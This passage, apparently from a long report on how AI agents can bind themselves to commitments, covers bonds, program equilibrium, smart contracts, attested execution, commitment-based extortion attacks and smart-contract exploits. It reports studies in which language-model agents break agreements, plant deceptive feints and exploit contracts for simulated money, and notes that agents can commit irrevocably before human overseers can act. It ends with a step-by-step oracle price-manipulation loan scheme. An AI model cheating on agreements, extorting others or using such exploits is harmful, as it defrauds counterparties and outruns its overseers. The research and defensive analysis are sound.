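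The threshold stays the same if an agent that escapes the first time keeps cheating. If it has a chance *p* of losing the bond *B* after each period of length *T*, on average it lasts 1/*p* periods and gains *gT*/*p* before losing the bond. The inequality already requires a bond of that size.

The model assumes that the agent's owner cares about average profit, that a cheat keeps what it took, and that each new identity needs a new bond. If the market can reverse the trades, a smaller bond is enough. The most doubtful assumption is that the gain builds up steadily. If an agent can take $20 million in one transaction, a faster response does not help, and the bond has to exceed $25 million. Sun and colleagues raise this objection to systems that rely on catching and penalising cheats, and cite a $20 million loss from such lopsided payoffs.

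Automatic penalties also hit honest agents by mistake. A program that checks an agent every half second makes 172,800 checks a day. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, an honest agent loses its $1,250 bond about once every six days, an average of $216 a day. If people enforced a $3 million bond instead, the agent's average loss would be the same if they wrongly took the bond once every 38 years.

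If *q* is the probability of a false alarm at each check, and the bond is only just large enough, an honest agent loses an average of *q* × *gT*/*p* per check. This loss is proportional to *q*/*p*, the ratio of false alarms to correct ones. If the designer makes the trigger less sensitive, so that it catches 40% of cheats instead of 80% but gives a tenth as many false alarms, the bond doubles to $2,500, but the honest agent's average loss falls to about $43 a day.

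The designer can also separate stopping an agent from punishing it. *T* is the time until the gains stop, so a program can freeze the agent's account after half a second, and people can decide later whether the agent forfeits the bond.

### Programs that read each other

In these examples, only one side binds itself. If both sides can bind themselves, they may cooperate where they otherwise would not. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the first player's payoff in dollars, then the second's.

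| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get $1 each instead of the $3 each would get if both cooperated. A promise to cooperate changes nothing, because neither player would want to keep it.

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz let each player submit a program that reads the other player's program before it chooses. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets $3. If only one does, it defects and the other player gets at most $1. Neither player can therefore gain by switching from it, even though they play only once. Reacting quickly gives no advantage, because both players submit their programs before either runs, and a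 person may take a week to write one.

Comparing texts is fragile, since one extra space makes two programs different. A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy its move, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld proposed that the program cooperate without simulating its opponent in a small share of cases, say 5%. Two programs of this kind simulate each other about 20 levels deep on average, until one simulation cooperates outright and the rest copy it. An opponent that always defects earns only $1.20 on average against such a program, so it would do better to cooperate.

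Commitments that refer to each other can also be circular. If two players each promise to cooperate if the other does, they keep their promises whether they both cooperate or both defect. In *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai and colleagues define conditional commitments in a way that avoids this circularity. They prove that in any two-player game, such commitments can support every feasible result that gives each player at least what it could secure on its own.

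In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself at least $1 by defecting. The theorem therefore covers both the result in which the two players always cooperate and one in which the first player defects half the time while the second always cooperates. In the latter, the first player averages $4 and the second $1.50, still more than the $1 it could guarantee itself. The theorem does not predict which result the players will reach, and a player who commits first may be able to impose a lopsided one.

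Conditional commitments work only if each side can understand what the other has submitted. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other players' strategies. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models read such code by showing them 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asking whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' descriptive titles and comments, and 84% when they also scrambled all the other names in the code. Newer models would probably do better, but a trader that misread one commitment in eight could not rely much on such commitments.

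The researchers also had agents write programs to play repeated games against each other. Only the agents told to deceive put feints into their code, and those agents did not earn much more than their opponents.

A large language model is a program, but nobody can tell what it will do next by reading its billions of parameters. Leskelä expects that advanced AI systems may remain as opaque to each other as people are. An agent can still bind itself through a short, separate program that it cannot alter, provided that others can verify that this program will run.

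### Deposits in a smart contract

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and runs as written, without anyone's further consent. Many computers keep copies of the program and check each other's results, so no single owner can cancel it. The simplest use is escrow, where the contract holds one party's money until the other has done its part.

Suppose one agent wants to sell another a data file for $60, and neither trusts the other to go first:

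1. The seller encrypts the file, sends it to the buyer and publishes a hash of the key.
2. The buyer deposits $60 in a smart contract. The contract pays the seller if it publishes the key within an hour, and otherwise returns the money.
3. The seller publishes the key to collect the $60, and the buyer uses the key to open the file.

The seller must reveal the key to get paid, and the buyer cannot take back its money once the key is public. The buyer still has to know that the encrypted file contains the right data, and the seller can sometimes show this with a zero-knowledge proof.

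Bushansky (2026), in *Smart Contracts Barter and Contract Law Theory*, quotes the view that smart contracts "make enforcement unavoidable" rather than just easier, and also quotes the legal scholar Max Raskin, who warns that automatic enforcement reduces the flexibility contracts usually have. If a storm knocks out the seller's connection for an hour, the code refunds the buyer, whereas a court might have given the seller more time.

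A smart contract can enforce payments only from assets it holds. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts between language-model agents in a board game where players need each other's coloured chips to cross certain squares. In one version, a program transferred a promised chip automatically when the partner reached the square. If the player who had promised the chip no longer had it, their score dropped to zero. This penalty gives players a strong reason to keep the chip, but it does not get the partner across the square. If the program had taken the chip into escrow when the players signed, the partner would have been sure to get it.

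### Proving which program is running

Smart contracts are public and, on Ethereum, have to wait for the next block. A trusted execution environment can respond in milliseconds and keep its data private. It is a protected area of a processor that can attest to outsiders which program it is running:

1. The processor loads the program into encrypted memory, so that the computer's operator cannot read or change it.
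2. It computes a hash of the program.
3. The other party sends a random number. The processor signs this number together with the hash, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
4. The other party checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it has agreed to.

The random number keeps the operator from reusing an old signature after changing the program.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) uses attestation to bind an AI agent that the other side cannot inspect. The agent runs inside a sealed environment, the Airlock, and can act only through the tools its contract lists. Each request must include a formal proof that the action complies with the contract. A small program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

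In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The Airlock holds a passport and the agency's €300 fee. The agent may spend at most €2,000, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. It first tries a hotel that pays the agency commission, but the hotel is rated 5, so the agent cannot prove that the booking is allowed. Later, a fraudulent email asks for the passport, and the agent cannot prove that the address belongs to the consulate. Once the agent can prove that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, it collects the €300 without needing the family's approval. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back.

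The family no longer has to trust the agent or respond at its speed, but it still has to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. If a booking tool charges a fee that its description leaves out, the agent can exceed the budget even with a valid proof. Ciliberto and colleagues have so far worked out the design for one agent under one contract.

Attestation shows only what a program will do if it runs, so an owner who keeps the machine in its own office can still cancel a threat by switching it off. The parties can make this expensive. For example, the owner can place a deposit in a smart contract that pays the deposit to the other side if the protected program stops sending signed messages.

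Physical tampering is a more serious problem, because attestation is worthless if somebody can extract the signing key or forge its signatures. In 2025, academic researchers published several physical attacks, including Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on protected environments in widely used Intel and AMD processors. Each required equipment costing about $1,000 or less and physical access to the machine. In some cases, the researchers obtained signing keys, which an attacker can use to falsely attest that a program is running with protection. Intel and AMD do not count physical attacks of this kind among those the products are meant to prevent.

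These attacks undermine one attraction of the Airlock, that anyone may host it because the parties check what runs and not who runs it. The parties now also need a host that has no stake in the contract and controls physical access to its machines well. A stolen key may work for many contracts at once, so a host with 1,000 escrows of €300 could gain €300,000 from an attack that costs a few hundred euros in parts. Requiring matching results from processors made by different manufacturers and held by different companies would force an attacker to break into several places.

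Cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly would remove the need to trust the hardware, but they are slow to produce. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that for neural networks the size of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, producing such a proof took 10 to 20 times as long as running the network. Proofs are much easier to produce for a short program that only decides who gets a deposit.

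### Contracts between language-model agents

Language-model agents often break agreements that nobody enforces. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents negotiated a catering contract and then carried it out over several simulated weeks, with uncertain prices, spoilage and delivery losses. Agents cheated cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of the runs, and making the contracts easier to fulfil did not stop them. Instructions not to cheat, or incentives against it, cut the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents then earned significantly less. Even at the lowest rate, an agent that signed 1,000 contracts a day would break about 28 of them.

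*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four remedies for defection, using six models and four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Without a remedy, all the models defected throughout. Contracts and mediators restored cooperation best. A contract made payments depend on what the players did. A mediator was a program with published rules that chose for any player who delegated the decision to it. Repeated play was much less effective when partners changed.

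A small payment is enough to make cooperation the best choice in the prisoner's dilemma above, whatever the other player does. Suppose each player deposits $3, which goes to the other if the depositor defects and the other cooperates. Defecting against a cooperator now earns $2 instead of $5, which is less than the $3 for cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns $3 instead of nothing, which is more than the $1 for defecting.

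ARIA funded an exploratory project on whether agents can write such contracts themselves. In ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, the researcher Samuele Marro reports that agents can devise useful contracts and enforce them as smart contracts, but he gives no figures. A related paper by his team, *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026), does include figures. In its experiment, agents negotiated agreements in plain language, and a coding model turned the agreements into Python programs. The programs ran in an isolated test environment, not on a blockchain, so the experiment tested how well agents draft and follow enforced rules, but not whether somebody could tamper with the enforcement.

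In a harder version of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent also chose between high and low effort, which the contract could not detect. The table shows how often agents reached the best joint result, averaged over five models.

| Agents' instructions | No contract | Unenforced contract | Contract enforced by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
| Neither | 9.2% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
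| Maximise the group's payoff | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

Enforcement helped the selfish agents. Without it, four of the five models never reached the best result. But agents without either instruction did as well under an unenforced contract as under an enforced one, so for them the agreement was enough. That result may not carry over to longer contracts, given how often agents broke the catering agreements.

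The selfish agents cooperated in 82% of games under enforced contracts but reached the best joint result in only about 40%, because many complied with the contract and then put in low effort. In the simpler version without hidden effort, the remaining shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. Huang and colleagues also prove that some loss is unavoidable if a contract must apply the same rule to situations that call for different actions, and no permitted rule makes the best action in each situation stable for selfish agents. They conclude that agents also need to care about one another's welfare. However, they created such agents by adding a line to the prompt, and a single selfish agent can exploit a group of them.

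Enforcement did harm in another of their experiments, where agents shared a fish pond and agreed on catch limits. The agents often set limits far below what the pond could sustain, and they renegotiated provably wasteful limits in only 12.2% of rounds. When fish grew back at a steady rate, the agents earned less under enforced contracts than with no contract at all. Selfish agents still tried to exceed the limit in 28.2% of rounds, even though the program cut their catch back to the limit each time.

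Huang and colleagues did not measure how faithfully the code matched the agreements, but their impression was that models translate such clauses well. In *On LLM-Assisted Generation of Smart Contracts from Business Processes*, Stiehle, Weytjens and Weber (2025) ran smart contracts that models had written from process descriptions and found that they fell short of the perfect reliability such contracts need. When an agent signs an agreement in plain language, the code may therefore apply different terms to its deposit.

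## Commitments used as an attack

Code that makes a party keep its promises can also make it carry out its threats. Suppose two agents, a proposer and a responder, are dividing $100. The proposer offers the responder a whole number of dollars from 1 to 99. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. The responder would accept even $1, because that is better than nothing, so the proposer offers $1 and keeps $99.

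Now, before the proposer makes an offer, the responder deploys a smart contract that will refuse anything below $99. The proposer reads the contract and can either keep $1 or get nothing, so it offers $99, and the responder has broken no rule.

In a Stackelberg attack, the attacker publicly binds itself to a strategy before the others choose theirs, so that their best reply benefits the attacker. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market in which a dominant firm commits first and its rival reacts.

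If the proposer can deploy a contract too, the result depends on who deploys first. A proposer that goes first can bind itself to offer $1 whatever happens. A responder that then demands $99 would only lose that $1.

| Who deploys a contract | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $99 | $1 |
| Responder only | $1 | $99 |
| Both, responder first | $1 | $99 |
| Both, proposer first | $99 | $1 |

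### Contracts as cuts in a tree

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) turns this idea into a general model. A game is a tree in which each fork is a player's decision and each end point gives the payoffs. A contract is a cut that removes some of its owner's branches. It must leave the owner at least one option at every remaining decision, and it must make the same cut in any two situations the owner cannot tell apart. Any program, however long, amounts to a cut, because the other players only need to know which moves its owner can still make.

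In the division of $100, the responder's contract removes "accept" after each offer from $1 to $98. For each of the 99 possible offers, a contract could remove "accept", remove "refuse" or leave both, so there are 3^99 possible contracts, about 1.7 × 10^47. The model finds the best one by adding a new first move, at which the responder picks a contract, and then solving the enlarged tree from the end backward.

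If two players can deploy contracts, the first player's contract can make a different cut for each contract the second player might deploy. The first player can therefore punish the second for binding itself in the wrong way, or for not binding itself at all. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach note that going first is never a disadvantage in this model, since a player can always deploy an empty contract that commits it to nothing.

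### Two escrows, one of them safe

A designer would like to know whether a mechanism still works when its participants can make such commitments. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) defines a game as Stackelberg resilient if letting the players commit, in any order, does not change the equilibrium payoffs. It also defines a weaker version, *k*-resilience, which requires this only when *k* of the players can commit.

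A game that withstands *k* contracts provably also withstands fewer. A game that withstands fewer may not withstand *k*, so a designer who tests contracts one at a time can miss an attack that uses several. A third party can sometimes defuse a threat with a counter-threat, but only by committing before the attacker does. If it commits last, everyone knows it will do whatever suits it best at that point.

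A computer can efficiently check resilience in a game between two players who see every earlier move. It works back from the ends of the game tree, listing the outcomes that the first player to commit could force. For example, the responder can force an offer of $99 because it can commit to refusing every other offer, and the proposer prefers $1 to nothing. If the rules allowed an offer of $100, the responder could not force it, because the proposer would get nothing either way. The designer runs the check once for each order in which the players could commit, and the running time grows at most with the square of the tree's size.

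In general, checking resilience is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Even a single contract among three players is hard to analyse if they cannot see all earlier moves. To prove this, Landis and Schwartzbach use a game in which one player's contract sets the inputs of a logic circuit and the other players' choices compute its output. The contract benefits that player only if some input makes the output true, and nobody knows a fast way to check this for every circuit. This rules out a quick test that works for all mechanisms, but a designer may still analyse a particular one by hand.

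Landis and Schwartzbach do this for two published escrow designs, both meant to let strangers trade safely. In the first, suppose a seller wants $60 for a data file that is worth $90 to the buyer:

1. The seller publishes a hash of the file and deposits $20.
2. The buyer deposits the $60 price and another $20.
3. The seller submits a file, and the buyer accepts or disputes it.
4. If the buyer disputes it, the program compares the file with the hash, and whoever was wrong loses $20.

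If the buyer and seller are both honest, the buyer gains $30. But the seller can deploy a contract that submits the right file only if the buyer has already bound itself to dispute it, and otherwise submits a wrong one. If the buyer gives in, it gets the right file but loses $20 by disputing it falsely, which leaves it $10 ahead. The buyer gives in because it would gain nothing by resisting.

The seller receives $60 in either case. The proof assumes that an indifferent seller picks the result that is worse for the buyer. The motive could be spite, or a very small bribe from a competitor of the buyer. In this simplified version, a deposit above $30 would stop the attack, because the buyer would rather lose the deal than the deposit. In the full version, where the seller can also submit garbage, no deposit is large enough.

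The attack works only because the buyer can deploy contracts too. If the seller alone could deploy them, it would have to submit its file before the buyer decided anything, and would have no threat left to make.

In the second design, the buyer deposits $60 and the seller delivers the file privately. If the buyer disputes the delivery and the seller contests this, each puts down a further deposit and an arbiter decides who gets the money. Suppose each further deposit is $60 and the arbiter is wrong one time in ten. A false dispute then brings the seller 0.9 × $60 − 0.1 × $60 = $48 on average instead of $60. The arbiter's mistakes therefore help protect the buyer, because they leave the seller no reason to provoke a false dispute. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that this design is resilient.

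### Attacks on auctions and competing sellers

Participants can also use contracts against the operator of an auction. In *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) consider users who bid for places in a block. Suppose a block has two places, and three users value a place at $90, $60 and $40 respectively and know each other's values. In a first-price auction, the top two bid just over $40 each.

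Now the $90 user deploys a contract. If the other two users commit to bidding one cent, it will bid two cents, and a lottery will decide which of them gets the remaining place. Otherwise it will bid just over $40 as usual. The table ignores the cents in the users' gains.

| | Ordinary auction | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| $90 user gains | $50 | $90 |
| $60 user gains | $20 | $30 on average |
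| $40 user gains | $0 | $20 on average |
| Block producer receives | $80 | 3 cents |

All three users are better off than in the ordinary auction, so the threat is only to return to it. If the $40 user deploys first, it can threaten to bid just over $60, which is more than the place is worth to it. The $90 user would then have to pay about $60 for the other place, gaining $30, so it prefers a lottery worth $45. This attack does leave the $90 user worse off, because it would have gained $50 in the ordinary auction.

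The attack fails if the values are too far apart. A middle user with a value of $85 would gain $45 in the ordinary auction but only $42.50 in the lottery, and so would refuse. In larger blocks, the attacker can win over such users by promising them places too. Landis and Schwartzbach show that the attack also works against EIP-1559, Ethereum's fee rule, and against second-price auctions under the same condition. The assumption that users know each other's values is false in practice, but they can often estimate them well.

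A seller can use the same power against its competitors. In *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2024) describe vendors selling identical popsicles to a customer on a one-way boardwalk. The vendors represent the producers of successive blocks, and the customer represents someone who wants a trade carried out. Suppose the trade is worth $10 in the next block and loses 10% of its value with each block of delay. Without contracts, the first seller can charge only $1, because the customer could get $9 of value from the second seller if that seller charged nothing.

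The first seller's contract sets its price as follows:

1. If any other seller commits to charging less than $10, the price is zero.
2. Otherwise, if the customer commits to buying here and making a side payment of $10, the price is also zero, and the seller keeps the side payment.
3. Otherwise, the price is $10.

A competitor that undercuts $10 sells nothing, because the customer takes the free offer in the first block. It would also sell nothing at $10, so it loses nothing by obeying. The customer then pays $10, ten times the earlier price.

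The other sellers do equally well whether or not they go along, so the result is fragile. The first seller can strengthen it by leaving the customer a few cents and raffling a small prize among the sellers who comply, but this becomes expensive if there are many to pay off. Landis and Schwartzbach believe the attack is not feasible today, partly because blockchain programs can use only a limited set of instructions. They describe it now so that designers can prepare.

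### Speed as a commitment

A firm can get some of this power without a contract if it reacts faster than its rivals. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) tracks the hourly prices of allergy drugs at five large American online retailers from April 2018 to October 2019. Two retailers changed prices at all hours, a third did so early each morning, and the other two usually did so just after midnight on Sundays.

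When one of the weekly retailers changed a product's price, the two fastest changed their own prices for that product 13% and 34% more often than usual over the next three days. The slower retailers also charged more than the fastest for identical products. The second-fastest charged 6.6% more, the daily retailer 9.6% more, and the weekly ones 28% and 33% more.

These gaps could have other causes, such as differences in costs, so they do not measure the effect of speed. Brown and MacKay fitted a model to the data and estimated that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% compared with a market in which all five set prices at the same time.

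A numerical example from their later work shows the mechanism. Two firms have no costs, and each sells 1 − 0.75*p* + 0.5*q* units when it charges *p* and its rival charges *q*. Each firm's most profitable price is (2 + *q*)/3. If both firms choose at the same time, both charge 1.00.

Suppose instead that one firm sets its price for a week and the other can respond immediately. The slow firm knows that the fast one will match part of any price cut, so cutting its price wins fewer customers than before. Its best price is 1.14, and the fast firm responds with 1.05. This response is believable without a contract because it is in the fast firm's own interest.

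*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) adds a longer commitment, in which the fast firm chooses a pricing rule it cannot easily replace. The table compares the extreme cases, in which the reaction is instant and the commitment lasts indefinitely.

| Advantage of firm A | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
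| Speed | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Commitment | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| None, but the firms form a cartel | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With both speed and commitment, A's program charges 1.93 as long as B charges 2.15, and otherwise switches to (2 + *q*)/3. If B charges anything else, its best price is 1.14, which earns it the same 0.76 as charging 2.15. A needs speed because B could otherwise profit from a price cut before A responded. A also needs commitment because, once B charged 2.15, A could earn 1.44 instead of 1.21 by cutting its own price to 1.38, and B would not raise its price if it expected this.

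A ends up with more than its share of a cartel's profit, although B considers only its current profit and has agreed to nothing. B does not have to know about the program. In simulations where B adjusted its price by a simple learning rule, A could still push it to charge more. In a letter to Britain's competition authority about their earlier model, MacKay and Brown wrote that the fast firm is not colluding but "has simply outmaneuvered its slower rivals", so a law against agreements may not apply to it.

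Real speed advantages are smaller than in the table. If A can reprice every 15 minutes and B once an hour, A's reaction is in effect for three quarters of each hour. With full commitment, A earns more than its cartel share once that fraction exceeds about half. An online marketplace could remove the speed advantage by letting all sellers change prices only at the same moments, much as a batch auction does. In the example, prices would fall to 1.14 and 1.05. But Brown and MacKay point out that a marketplace that cares mainly about its sellers' profits has a reason to keep the differences in speed.

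### Racing to bind first

If the first to commit gets $99, both sides will hurry to commit, even before they know enough to choose well. Daniel Kokotajlo described this danger in a 2019 essay, *The Commitment Races problem*. Suppose each of two agents either commits at once to demanding $99 or waits to see what the other does. If both wait, they split the $100 equally. The table gives the first agent's payoff in dollars, then the second's.

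| | Second waits | Second binds |
|---|---|---|
| First waits | 50, 50 | 1, 99 |
| First binds | 99, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both agents use the same strategy and neither can see the other's choice, the only equilibrium is for each to bind itself with 98% probability. The demands then clash 96% of the time, and each agent gets $1.98 on average instead of $50. Most of this loss comes from the size of the demand. If the demand were $60 instead of $99, each agent would bind itself only 20% of the time and get $48 on average.

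Committing hastily can backfire even when only one side commits. Suppose the responder commits to refusing any offer below $99 without finding out that the proposer pays a $2 fee to make an offer. The proposer would lose $1 by offering $99, so it makes no offer, and the responder gets nothing. If the responder had asked first, it could have demanded $97. But asking takes time, and the proposer might use that time to commit first. Human overseers are in an even worse position, since an agent can make an irrevocable commitment before they know there is anything to decide.

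One proposed remedy is to make commitments conditional on one another, like the programs that cooperate with copies of themselves. Each agent could deploy a contract that splits the money equally if the other's contract does the same, and otherwise leaves its owner uncommitted. Two such contracts produce an equal split whichever is deployed first, so neither agent has to hurry.

However, the attacks on the escrow and the popsicle sellers are conditional commitments too. A contract that can read another contract to reward fairness can also read it to punish disobedience. Punishment is technically easier, because a threat can demand that the victim deploy one exact text, whereas a fair contract has to recognise other fair contracts in any form. The agents may also disagree about what is fair. If one contract requires equal shares and the other requires shares in proportion to costs, neither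 condition is met. An agent whose own contract leaves it free still has to give in to a rival that has unconditionally demanded $99.

Another remedy is simultaneous commitment. If all parties submit sealed contracts by a deadline, no contract can react to another's text. No agent then commits first, but their commitments can still clash, because the table already describes two agents that cannot see each other's choice. The organiser also has to make sure that nobody committed beforehand, which is difficult because an attacker can deploy its contract on another blockchain or stake money or its reputation on carrying out the threat. Simultaneous commitment also does not restore the result the designer intended. In their first paper, Brown and MacKay show that when firms submit pricing rules at the same time, prices stay above the competitive level if any rule depends on a rival's price.

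An agent can also refuse to let its choice depend on what the other did first. If a responder expects the proposer to offer $50 regardless of any contract, the responder has no reason to deploy one that demands $99. Leskelä adds that a threat often works only if its target examines the evidence that it is real. Simple automatic devices are an exception because their workings are plain to see, and a short public smart contract is probably one of these.

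Such a refusal is itself a commitment, and it must be believable before the other side acts. Landis and Schwartzbach find that enough users who refuse to comply can stop the attack on block auctions, but only if they deploy their own contracts before the attacker does. If the responder has already bound itself, a stubborn proposer gives up its last dollar and changes nothing. If both sides are stubborn and disagree about the right division, both get nothing.

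A general policy of ignoring earlier commitments would also defeat useful ones. A market that automatically freezes the account of any agent caught cheating relies on agents responding to that threat. An agent that ignored the threat to protect itself from extortion would cheat as if the safeguard did not exist. To avoid this, the agent has to distinguish extortion from legitimate enforcement, and there is no generally accepted test for this that a program could apply.

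## What the proofs leave out: software errors, false data and outside bets

Every proof about a mechanism assumes a model of the game, which lists who takes part, what they can do and what they want. Participants can therefore profit from manipulating a mechanism even when the proof is correct. For example, a responder that commits to refusing any offer below $99 is making a move that the theorem's model leaves out. The program that runs the mechanism may also differ from the model, the data it receives may be false, or the participants may want something that the model omits.

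### What a verified contract guarantees

Suppose the seller of the computing hour writes the second-price auction as a smart contract. The program stores the highest and second-highest bids so far, both initially zero. When a new bid exceeds the stored highest, the program moves the old highest to second-highest and stores the new bid as the highest. It ignores any other bid.

If the program reads the bids in the order $40, $60, $90, it correctly charges the winner $60. If it reads $90 first, it ignores the other two bids and the winner pays nothing. Of the six possible orders, three give the right price, one gives $40 and two give zero. The proof of strategy-proofness is still correct, but it applies to an auction that always charges the second-highest bid, and this program doesn't always do that. The $90 bidder can therefore save $60 by getting its bid read first.

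A programmer who tested the contract only with rising bids would miss the error. Formal verification covers all inputs at once. The programmer writes down a property the program should have, and a tool tries to prove it or to find an input that violates it. Here the property is that the two stored numbers are always the two highest bids so far. It holds at the start, so the tool has to show that each new bid *b* preserves it:

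- If *b* is above the highest bid, the program updates both numbers correctly.
- If *b* is not above the second-highest, nothing should change, and nothing does.
- If *b* is above the second-highest but not above the highest, it should become the second-highest, but the program ignores it.

The last case fails, and the tool reports a counterexample, such as a bid of $90 followed by one of $60. Adding one line of code fixes the error. The proof then covers any number of bids in any order, which testing cannot do.

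Verification proves only that a contract has the properties somebody wrote down. If nobody required it to return the losers' deposits, a contract that keeps them passes. A contract that accepts the operator's fake bid of $89 also passes. The proof also assumes that the compiler works and that any other contracts involved behave as described. The property people care about most, that nobody can profit at the others' expense, is the hardest to write down because it depends on everything else on the blockchain. In 2022, for example, an attacker borrowed enough votes from lenders on the blockchain to empty the Beanstalk protocol.

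Economic models also use exact numbers, whereas programs round. Xiao, Killian and colleagues report that in November 2025 an attacker stole over $120 million from the trading application Balancer by exploiting code that rounded in the wrong direction.

The owner often cannot correct an error in a smart contract's code. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 541 past attacks on smart contracts, and only 153 involved a design that lets the owner replace the code. A contract that nobody can change makes a good binding commitment, but nobody can fix its errors either.

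### How well AI agents find the flaws

Researchers can measure this ability in dollars by copying a blockchain as it stood on a past date and letting an agent attack the copy. Xiao and colleagues, working in research programmes that included Anthropic's fellowship, built a benchmark called SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They gave ten models up to eight one-hour attempts at each contract. Together, the models exploited 207 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

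The models may have read about many of these attacks in training. Three models together exploited 19 (56%) of the contracts that attackers hit only after the models' training data ended, for up to $4.6 million. The comparable success rate a year earlier was 2%. The researchers estimate that simulated takings doubled every 1.3 months, but this estimate depends on very few cases, because two contracts account for 92% of the $4.6 million.

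An attacker who doesn't know which contracts have flaws has to pay for the failures too. If a scan costs *c*, the agent can exploit a share *q* of contracts, and each of those yields *V* on average, scanning is profitable when

*q* × *V* > *c*.

In October 2025, Xiao and colleagues ran two agents on copies of 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. For the agent based on GPT-5, the average revenue (*q* × *V*) was $1.30 per contract and the cost of running the agent (*c*) was $1.22, so it would have made only 8 cents per contract. But *c* has been falling as models need fewer tokens, and *V* depends mostly on how much money a contract holds. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

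In February 2026, OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released EVMbench, on which the best agent exploited 72.2% of a selected set of flaws. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, suspected that the models had seen many of these flaws before, so they tested five agents on 22 real incidents that happened after the models' release, with six hours per incident and no hints. None of the 110 attempts made a profit, although in a separate test the best agent recognised 13 of 20 flaws. Zhou works at the security firm BlockSec, which has an interest in the result. With only 22 incidents, zero successes is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 13%, at 95% confidence.

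Peng, Huang and colleagues published the newest results in *Beyond Copying* (October 2026). They rebuilt 203 public cases as small local copies, then altered each one so that the published attack no longer worked but the flaw remained. Six models had an hour per task and internet access. The table shows the best result on each task.

| Test | Finding the flaw | Exploiting it | Repairing it |
|---|---|---|---|
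| *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, fresh incidents, March 2026 | 65% | 0% | not tested |
| *CyberChainBench*, June 2026 | 37.5% | 43.7% | 23.4% |
| *Beyond Copying*, October 2026 | 46.6% | 65.2% | 62.3% |

The tasks behind the rise from 0% to 65.2% differ too much for it to measure seven months of progress. In CyberChainBench, agents were told which function contained the flaw, and the 43.7% is the average share of the original attacker's profit that they obtained, not a success rate. In the October test, agents could look for published attacks online. When two of the models were given a published answer, their success rate was 85.2% on the unaltered contracts and 72.1% on the most heavily altered ones, so they could usually adapt an old attack to new conditions.

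That test included no GPT, Claude or Gemini model. The best performer, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, cost 21 cents per exploit task. At that price, a designer cannot rely on a contract's obscurity to keep its flaws hidden.

Defenders can use the same agents before the contract holds any money. *EvoPoC* (2026), a system that tests suspected flaws by trying to exploit them in simulation, found 21 previously unknown flaws. Developers acknowledged or fixed 16 of them, which the researchers say helped protect $70.6 million. The researchers earned $2,900 in rewards, about 0.004% of that sum. This reward scheme is itself poorly designed, because someone who cared only about money would have done better to exploit the flaws.

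*When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) points out that an attacker needs one profitable flaw, while defenders have to check every reported flaw by hand. Repairs can also break legitimate transactions. In CyberChainBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs blocked 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of the repairs also left legitimate transactions working.

### Prices that somebody can move

A contract can be free of errors and still act on false information. Sun and colleagues note that even when a commitment is credible, its inputs may be inaccurate. A blockchain program cannot look up a share price or a delivery date by itself, so it relies on an oracle, which is a service or another contract that reports such facts.

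Suppose a lender accepts tokens as security and lends half their value. It takes the price from the liquidity pool with 100 tokens and $10,000, which implies $100 per token. An attacker owns another 100 tokens, worth $10,000, and should be able to borrow $5,000. Instead, it does the following:

1. It buys 50 tokens from the pool for $10,000. The pool now holds 50 tokens and $20,000, so its price is $400.
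2. It deposits its own 100 tokens. The lender values them at $40,000 and lends $20,000.
3. It sells the 50 tokens back to the pool for $10,000, and the price returns to $100.

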